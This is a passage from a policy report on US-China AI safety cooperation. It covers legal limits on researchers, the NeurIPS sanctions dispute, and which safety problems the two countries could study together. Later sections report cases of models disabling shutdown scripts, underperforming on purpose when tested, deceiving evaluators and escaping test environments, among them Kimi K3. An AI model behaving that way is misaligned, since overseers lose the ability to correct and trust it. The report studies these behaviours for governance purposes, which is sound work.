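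Laws can forbid particular acts, such as shipping an advanced chip without a licence. They can also have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because they fear an investigation or a penalty. That fear may last long after a law is repealed.

### Limits on people

#### American investigations and visas

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, and ended it in February 2022. Prosecutors used existing laws on trade secrets, fraud and false statements, and charged some academics with hiding from the agencies that funded their research that they held Chinese posts or received Chinese funding. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and some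 cases were still open.

In one of the best-known cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 over what he had told the Department of Energy about his Chinese ties. They dropped the charges a year later. When the Justice Department closed the initiative, it said it had found no racial bias in its decisions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

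Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas. It applies to people with past or present ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department has not published a list of the organisations, so applicants may not know whether an earlier degree disqualifies them. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year out of American graduate programmes in science and engineering. President Biden kept it in force, and it has no end date.

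American visa policy in 2025 was hard to predict. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students "aggressively", including those in critical fields. In August, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September, he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Government guidance exempted most students who were already in the country. As a result, it became much harder for an American laboratory to hire a graduate from Tsinghua than a Chinese student who had just finished at Berkeley.

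#### Chinese travel controls

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer.

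In September, agencies extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) again relies on unnamed sources, who were unsure whether the extension applied to the families of everyone already under the controls.

No published regulation seems to contain this approval requirement, but China has published a general regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the main articles in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other national authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial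 or technological security.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the regulation, stress that the authorities need an actual violation to stop someone from leaving, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. Yet the approval system that Bloomberg describes selects people largely by the work they do. An AI scientist who has broken no rule may be free to leave under the regulation and still need permission in practice.

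The regulation also gives the authorities wide discretion. It sets no maximum length for a technology-related ban, whereas bans for fraudulently obtaining travel documents last from six months to three years. The authorities must give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, except where this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since these bans are meant to protect technological security, officials could probably use that exception often.

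In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how China applies the rules. By 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that tracks trade rules, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology ban. But China had already used other means to stop people from leaving. The Financial Times reported that authorities investigating the sale to Meta of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China.

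These controls matter for safety work because meetings abroad are one of the main ways the two communities get to know each other. Chinese companies have still taken part despite the controls. Their staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus in the same month as Bloomberg's first report, though some may have done so without travelling.

### Limits on institutions and money

Exporters need a licence to supply American goods, software or technology covered by export rules to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added SenseTime and Megvii in October 2019, Z.ai in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025. BAAI is one of the most natural Chinese partners for safety research because it co-hosted the IDAIS session in Beijing a year before its listing and belongs to CnAISDA.

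A listing does not forbid Americans from meeting BAAI's staff, reading their papers or writing one with them. The export rules generally do not cover research that the participants intend to publish openly. But someone at the American university has to decide whether the rules cover each piece of unpublished code or data, and may find it easier to advise a professor to choose another partner.

The US Defense Department uses a separate list when it funds research, the 1286 list, which covers foreign institutions it considers a risk and is named after a section of the defence act for 2019. On 19 October 2026 the department announced that the universities it had reviewed had fully "mitigated" their relationships with listed institutions, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). Mitigation could mean ending a partnership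 or only keeping the partner away from the funded work.

China's commerce ministry responded that such measures force American institutions into "taking sides". This fairly describes the incentive, since a university may give up a lawful partnership to protect its defence grants. Still, a government can reasonably ask who else has access to research it funds.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. It also requires universities to report to the National Science Foundation gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China and a few other countries. Ordinary co-authorship does not count as membership in such a program, but a researcher who fails to disclose a Chinese post or grant can face serious consequences even if the research is harmless.

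In December 2024, the two governments renewed the science and technology agreement they first signed in 1979, extending it for five years from that August. The new version covers only basic research, and the State Department said that it excludes critical and emerging technologies, which normally include AI. The agreement therefore provides little help to joint AI safety projects, but universities can work together without it.

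A Chinese law in force since 2017 requires foreign non-profit organisations to register in China or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner, with an exception for exchanges between universities. An American safety charity therefore depends more on official goodwill than an American professor does. Rules that followed the Data Security Law of 2021 require organisations to get a government assessment before sending "important data" abroad. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security but does not clearly define them. A Chinese researcher who wants to share records of a model's failures could reasonably worry about both laws.

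Under Article 5 of the new regulation, China may also refuse entry to foreigners on its countermeasures lists. An American whom China sanctioned for work on export controls, for example, could be unable to attend an AI safety meeting in Shanghai.

### Limits on technology

#### Chips

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and closed several gaps a year later. It loosened the rules in January 2026. Officials now decide case by case whether to allow sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, with conditions on quantity, testing and use, while the most powerful chips remain much harder to sell. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

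Chip controls can affect what each team can do, though they do not stop researchers from talking to each other. Testing a small open-weight model takes little computing power, but retraining a very large one to see whether its safeguards survive takes far more. A Chinese university may have to leave the retraining to its American partner.

#### The distillation accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. A White House memo made the same accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote the memo and planned to share information about such attempts with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

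On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency published a more detailed advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using millions of exchanges to extract capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The companies allegedly got around access rules in several ways and shared bulk-bought premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government was "likely" aware, a weaker claim than that it gave the orders.

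China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had accused American developers of using Chinese examples to train their models.

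The ministry's reply does not address the most serious part of the American complaint. Distillation is a common technique, but a company that uses it can still break another company's terms or disguise who is asking the questions. Much of the American evidence probably comes from the logs of the accused companies' competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

The advisory is a warning and does not itself forbid anything, but it could make safety research harder. A tester may send a model thousands of unusual prompts from one account, which monitoring software can flag as distillation. American companies that already refuse Chinese customers now have another reason to turn away Chinese testers. The accusations also involve companies with links to joint safety work, including Alibaba and Z.ai.

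### The dispute over NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that seemed to exclude many Chinese researchers. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the organisers refused papers from anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals or affiliated with a listed person or organisation. American law generally forbids dealings with those on the list, which includes 873 Chinese entities.

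The handbook, however, linked to a Treasury search tool that also covers other lists, which caused much of the alarm. One of them restricts American investment in companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Investing in these companies is different from reviewing papers by their engineers, but readers of the handbook reasonably concluded that the conference had banned the engineers. In 2004, the Treasury had told the IEEE, an engineering society, that it could review and edit papers even from countries under American embargoes.

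Chinese organisations reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on 25 March and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The Chinese Association of Automation followed on 26 March. Caixin Global (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from conference roles. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and said papers accepted there would not count in its evaluations.

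The organisers apologised the same day. In NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), they blame poor communication between the foundation and its lawyers, and say they never meant to go further than the law requires. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that they first replaced the link with one to a Treasury page on sanctioned people and companies. A later version of the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) refers authors to State Department guidelines without explaining who is eligible. SDNs presumably still cannot submit papers, but researchers at Huawei apparently can.

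CAST kept its own measures in place after the apology. By April, the American rule that started the dispute had gone, and the remaining pressure on Chinese authors came from CAST. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that month that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear that submitting would look "politically incorrect" at home and damage their careers.

The boycott was only partial. CAST allowed China's academic societies to judge the papers on their merits, and the organising committee for the December conference in Sydney includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Comparing the number of papers from Chinese institutions with the 2025 figure would show how many researchers stayed away.

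### A joint evaluation, step by step

Suppose a university in California and one in Shanghai want to test whether an open-weight model will help users carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous chemicals. Neither is on a restricted list, and they plan to publish everything that is safe to publish. The table shows the likely legal position in late 2026, though the details of a real project could change some of the answers.

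| Step | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each team downloads the model and runs it on its own computers | Lawful | American export rules do not cover published model weights |
| The teams agree on ordinary test questions and a scoring method | Lawful | Research intended for open publication generally falls outside the rules |
| They exchange unpublished technical details about chemical weapons | Barred without a licence | Export controls can apply to knowledge in an email as well as to equipment |
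| The California team pays for its part with a federal grant | Needs review | The team must make the required disclosures, and a defence grant brings a check against the 1286 list |
| The Shanghai team logs in to servers in California | Needs review | Access may release controlled software or support a forbidden use |
| The California team ships a server with the most advanced AI chips to Shanghai | Barred without a licence | The chip controls apply to universities too |
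| The teams share records of real users' conversations | Needs review, and may be barred | A US rule of April 2025 limits transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to China, and Chinese law limits exports of important data |
| A doctoral student from Shanghai visits California | Needs a visa, and may be barred | Proclamation 10043 may apply, and some Chinese AI staff need approval to travel |
| The teams publish a joint paper | Lawful | Both universities may first check it for sensitive content |

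The main part of the project is lawful. The teams could run the same questions on separate computers, compare results by video and meet in Singapore if they need to. They could also leave out the technical details of chemical weapons, but that would make the test less thorough.

If BAAI were the Chinese partner, the American university would have to review any unpublished software or data more carefully before sending it. If the teams wanted to compare the model with Claude, Anthropic's access rules would bar the Shanghai team from using Claude, even where the law allowed it.

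The number of reviews is itself a burden. A professor with a six-month grant may decide that a lawful project is not worth three months of forms, especially if she could do a similar study with colleagues in London. No official would have refused permission, and the abandoned project would not appear in the statistics.

### Did the rules cause the decline in joint work?

Joint work has become less common relative to the two countries' output, but China also closed its borders during the pandemic, and Chinese researchers gained many more potential partners at home. The best studies try to separate these influences by comparing researchers more exposed to the tensions with similar researchers who were less exposed.

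*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect on the life sciences of investigations by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which from 2018 targeted scientists suspected of hiding foreign ties. The study used the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, particularly when the study took citations into account. The difference was greater in fields that had relied more on NIH funding or on Chinese partners.

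A comparison group controls for changes that affected all international research equally, but it only partly controls for the pandemic, because China kept its borders closed much longer than most countries.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem because its results on students end in 2019. It uses career histories and publications in science and engineering. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues also found that rising anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2–6%.

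Most of that period came before the China Initiative began in November 2018, so the results on students are better evidence about political tension in general, including the trade war and earlier visa restrictions, than about the Initiative's prosecutions.

Research in China suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers on average and worked with less accomplished co-authors. The effect was larger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

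None of these studies measures the effect on AI research separately. That effect could be smaller, because AI researchers do not need money from the National Institutes of Health, can often move to a company, and can study a Chinese model without a Chinese partner. It could also be larger, because governments consider AI more sensitive.

#### Evidence of fear

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence of a chilling effect. The survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in fields including computer science and engineering. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about working with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

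People who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond, and no matching survey exists from before 2018, so the figures do not measure how much the China Initiative added. Far more people think about leaving than leave, and most of the Chinese AI researchers in the Carnegie study stayed.

Most of the evidence about AI researchers comes from interviews. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. He had seen "very few, if any" US-China collaborations. WIRED's count of joint NeurIPS papers shows that this is not true of the whole field, though it may be true of his colleagues. A professor at a leading public university said his department now struggles to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blamed the chilling effect, but better opportunities in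 China would have the same result.

There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers in China. They may be less willing to tell a stranger that they fear their own government, so the lack of data is not evidence that they worry less.

### Are the rules worth their cost?

The security argument for the American rules is based partly on real cases of theft and military links. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A House of Representatives committee on China reported in 2025 that about 1,400 papers from the previous two years had both US Defense Department funding and Chinese co-authors, and that more than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research or industry.

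China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Even a well-intentioned scientist in Beijing may therefore be unable to refuse an official who asks for a partner's unpublished results.

Critics answer that the Chinese military can read a published paper whether or not it has a Chinese co-author. The House committee's figures are evidence of contact, and the committee did not have to show that each paper had helped a weapons programme. The critics' objection is strong for fully open research but weaker for skills people learn by working together, such as knowing which failed experiments not to repeat. Those skills are a large part of what makes a long collaboration useful, so a government cannot easily keep the benefit of close ties and remove all the risk.

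Chip controls are relatively easy to defend because they apply to identifiable goods, as are checks on partners in military research, which closely match the risk. Proclamation 10043 is harder to defend because it can exclude a student based on where he took his first degree, even if he wants to study fairness in hiring software. The China Initiative was harder still to defend as a way of preventing espionage, because many of its academic cases were about paperwork and the fear it caused spread far beyond the people it charged.

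China also has security concerns. The American government wants to slow China's progress in advanced chips, and American companies can offer Chinese engineers very large salaries. China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus because China did not want to lose the technology and the people. A company's founder may know enough to greatly help a foreign competitor, so some control over technology transfer is no more surprising in China than in the United States.

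But restricting that founder's children protects a model's secrets only very indirectly, so the real purpose may be to make sure the founder comes home. Bloomberg also notes that ambitious engineers may respond by leaving China earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to control. China would then lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

Neither country appears to have a general exemption for safety research. Officials could reduce much of the uncertainty without giving up their main controls, for example by confirming in writing that universities may jointly test published models with published methods. Researchers in China would also need to know that they can travel to discuss the results.

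## Which safety problems could the two sides work on together?

A safety problem suits joint work if both sides care about it and can share the work without unacceptable risk. Many problems meet only one of these conditions. Both governments worry about AI-assisted hacking, for example, but neither wants to tell the other where its power grid is weakest. A joint study of gender bias in photo captions would reveal no secrets, but senior officials would probably have little interest in it.

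### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages and collected 430 quotations about risks from AI or ways of governing it. Two of the researchers then separately graded how closely the countries agreed on each subject, and discussed their differences until they settled on a grade. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with clear differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

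| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI content; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
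| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlap is mostly on subjects where agreement is easy. NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, and it is hard to imagine a government that would object. Dangerous capabilities, where joint work could prevent the most harm, are only in the moderate group, and the differences there are sometimes large:

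- Chemical and biological weapons: American documents mention these often, and ask how much AI adds to what someone could already find online. CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography.
- Cyberattacks: documents from both countries mention them. The American ones also worry about improving the hacking abilities of rival countries.
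- Loss of control: some Chinese documents mention models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but American documents discuss this much more.
- Persuasion: American developers treat it as a potentially dangerous ability. Chinese documents rarely do, although China already regulates algorithms that could mobilise public opinion.

Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately left out international declarations, in which governments tend to be polite. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump has since rescinded that order. The comparison is therefore a better guide to American officials' views in 2024 than to their current ones.

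For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched in Chinese and English for public statements about the most extreme risks. They started with terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and gave priority to statements by officials and by experts likely to advise them. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. US Representative Beyer had said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too serious to ignore.

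Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged these risks, so their collection can show that some influential people in each country worry about them, but not how common the worry is. They also found a clear difference in a 2024 document by TC260, the Chinese standards committee. In it, the committee told companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them to suspend any user who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day.

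### What has changed in China since 2024

Chinese official writing about loss of control has become much more specific. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, having prepared it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The previous versions appeared in 2024 and 2025.

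TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The preface calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself. The framework also describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

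An American safety researcher would recognise most of this list, but might be surprised that its entry on supply chains counts some countries' export controls as a safety risk. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, notes that the framework also covers threats to ideological security, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides. The United States could hardly endorse the whole document, but American and Chinese researchers could still use its list of model behaviours as a starting point for shared tests.

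The framework is good evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about, but weaker evidence of what companies do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the new version recommends that developers check safety during training but is only guidance. It gives no outside evaluator a legal right to ongoing access.

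Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published its latest annual report on AI safety in China in July 2026. It found that the number of papers on frontier AI safety published in China each month rose by about 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column in the Korea Times. An earlier Concordia AI report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months to May 2024. Safety's share of all Chinese AI research may have grown much less than the number of papers.

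Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year. The other five may have run tests, since most new public models must pass government checks before release, but researchers cannot compare results that companies keep private. Some developers are doing more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department.

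### Do the two sides fear the same things?

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Western experts too often assume that China shares their concerns. Chinese leaders and company founders seldom describe AI as a threat to human existence. Chinese developers have less computing power, so they expect it to take much longer for AI to start rapidly improving itself. For now, officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten Communist Party rule.

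Other Chinese sources support these priorities. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A Chinese report on AI agents in 2026 dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also included ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about control.

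Chan also finds that Chinese officials have begun to pay special attention to two large-scale risks, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. This finding is compatible with the view of Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, who told Reuters that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries the interview, also reports that in May 2026 Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and that China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

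President Xi said in July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman responded in September to warnings from American AI researchers by calling for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control". The draft standard is better evidence than these statements, which are easy to make, because companies would have to follow it.

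Recent accidents with American and Chinese models have also given both countries a practical reason to care about escaping agents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gone beyond the limits of their tests, and so has Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several of these cases. Kimi K3 got out of one of the British government's AI Security Institute's testing environments.

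Shared concern about cyberattacks is harder to interpret. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. American officials have similar worries about Chinese hackers. If each government mainly fears the other, the subject only appears to meet the first condition, because each would weaken its own ability to attack by helping the other defend itself. The two governments have more in common when the attacker is a criminal group or an AI agent acting on its own. Zhao also thinks cooperation is most practical on uncontrollable agents, misuse by non-state groups and incident notification. The United States had proposed a mechanism for incident notification before the September summit.

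American officials may welcome joint work on testing but reject anything that looks like a limit on development. Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration also set up a review of models before release, which the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary. On the Chinese side, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another way to contain Chinese technology.

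### Four risks of sharing safety research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on safety could harm a participant.

- General advances in capability: safety research can make AI more powerful everywhere, including for harmful purposes. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.
- Relative gains: a rival may learn more from the project than its partner does. This matters most to the country that is ahead.
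- Sensitive information: a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- Opportunities for harm: a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse computers that the other side provided for safety research.

They considered how these risks apply to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can or will do. The table summarizes their analysis.

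| | General advances | Relative gains | Sensitive information | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Usually small | Usually small, if both sides already know what is being claimed | Significant, since inspectors may see chips and security systems | A hidden backdoor could make a false claim pass |
| Protocols | Very small | Very small | Small, outside national security practices | Little direct risk, but a country may steer a standard to suit itself |
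| Infrastructure | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Possible, but progress on a shared system is easier to notice | Possible, if it builds on national facilities | Large, through tampering or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers aim for a high score | Significant for methods that bring out a model's full abilities | Large for cyberattacks, small for bias | Small for a shared set of questions, larger for joint access to models |

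Bucknall and colleagues favour protocols because these mostly record what both sides already know. Without explaining how they train their agents, two companies can agree that an incident report should state when an agent escaped. The main danger is political. Governments and companies sometimes use standards to promote their own products, and officials could weaken the science to reach an agreement.

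The case for working together on verification is less obvious because the table shows two substantial risks, though Bucknall and colleagues think developers can reduce both. A device that doesn't need details of a chip's design to work would reveal less about the hardware. Publishing the verification software and paying people to find faults in it would make a backdoor harder to hide. Joint development is also especially useful for verification because each country is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build.

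They do not rule out work on infrastructure or evaluations, where the risk varies greatly with the project. Their ranking shows where cooperation is easier, but they do not try to measure which area would bring the greatest benefit. Chinese researchers might rank the risks differently. For example, a Chinese official might worry less about sharing a new training method than about letting Americans count the advanced chips in a Chinese data centre.

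### Example: verifying how much computing power a developer used

Verification only checks whether a developer's claim is true, such as a claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the level at which Biden's order required American developers to report. It differs from evaluation, which tests what the finished model can do.

The basic calculation is simple:

total operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

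With invented but plausible figures, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and the claim would be true. If the developer also used 10,000 similar chips in an undeclared data centre, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶, and the claim would be false. An inspector therefore has to confirm that the records for the known chips are accurate, and also that no other chips were used, which is much harder to confirm.

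Scientists at the IDAIS session in Venice called for research on verification, and Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap between the two sides on outside audits. Official interest is less certain. Trump and Xi have set no joint limit on training, so there is currently no such limit to verify. A verification method could still be useful, because governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know they could detect cheating. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Korea Times, expects leaders to "assume the worst" when they cannot see what the other side is doing.

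The four risks differ between research on the method and a real inspection. Two universities could train a small model on ordinary chips, with one team hiding some of the work and the other trying to find it. This would probably not improve anyone's frontier models, and neither team would have to reveal a company's secrets. They could publish the software so that outsiders could check it for backdoors.

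A real inspection would be far more sensitive. American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors were studying their security, and Chinese companies would worry that chip counts could help Washington tighten export controls. University researchers can begin work on the method now, but only the two governments could agree to inspections.

### Example: testing a model for biological-weapons knowledge

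American concern about the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons is well established. Chinese concern is more recent and less consistent. A draft of TC260's 2024 standard mentioned this use, but a later draft left it out. In July 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction at a meeting in Shanghai, according to AI Safety in China. China's later white paper on arms control covered AI and dual-use chemicals but not biological weapons. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to biological risks.

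The subject therefore meets the first condition, though with less certainty than loss of control does. Chan points out that neither country wants terrorists to use AI to create viruses. Yet the two countries might design different tests. A content test checks whether the model produces forbidden text. An "uplift" test measures whether someone with the model gets further than someone with only the internet and textbooks. A model could pass the content test by refusing to name a dangerous organism, yet fail the uplift test by helping a user solve a laboratory problem.

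The work itself carries serious risks, and each of the four applies differently:

- General advances in capability: the test does not improve a model directly. But a score gives anyone who is trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.
- Relative gains: testers use special instructions and tools to bring out a model's full abilities. A partner could use the same techniques to improve its own models.
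- Sensitive information: a good set of questions shows which steps government experts consider most difficult and important. That is useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.
- Opportunities for harm: joint testing may give partners access to unreleased models or to the computers that run the tests.

Export controls may also bar the teams from exchanging some technical details. The teams therefore could not run the full test together, but they could work together on parts of it. They could agree on how to set up an expert comparison group, how many attempts a model gets, whether testers turn off its safeguards, and how to report the result. Each country would then write its own dangerous questions, test its own models, and keep the questions and answers secret.

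Comparing the results would still be difficult. If an American model answered 60% of American questions correctly and a Chinese model answered 40% of Chinese ones, the Chinese questions might be harder. The teams could partly solve this by giving both models the same harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work. That would show how the models compare on general skill, but not on the dangerous steps.

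One country could also run its questions on the other country's model inside a secure system that hides the questions from the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues note that early experiments suggest such systems are possible. The systems would have to be extremely reliable before a government trusted them with biological secrets. For now, the teams would do better to practise on harmless material.

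### Other candidates

The same two conditions give more mixed results for other subjects. The last column suggests a project that would avoid the largest risks.

| Topic | Do both sides care? | Can they share the work? | Possible first project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes, and China has extensive labelling rules | Mostly | Labels that software in both countries can read |
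| Bias | Yes, but its meaning depends partly on the society | Yes, in most cases | English and Chinese tests in which each team writes questions about its own society |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Yes, increasingly | Mostly, with published models and simulated networks | A common way to record what an agent did |
| Models that hide their abilities | Yes, among experts and in TC260's framework | Partly, since study of a model's inner workings can also improve it | Tests on open-weight models that researchers have trained to underperform |
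| Theft of model weights | Yes | Only in general terms, since each side may suspect the other | A basic standard for controlling access |
| Politically sensitive answers | Yes, but they want different outcomes | There is no shared goal | None |

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops ways to trace the origin of digital content, involve Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. They also recommend talks, limited to the safety of commercial products, on standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Companies that want to sell the same product in both countries would have a good reason to attend.

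Bias may be the easiest problem to work on together. The work requires no military secrets, and researchers in each country know things that the others do not. The Chinese developer Baichuan has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases outside China, and American teams probably have the same problem with biases in China. A joint project might do little to prevent a catastrophe, but preventing discrimination is worthwhile anyway, and the researchers would learn whether they could agree on a method.

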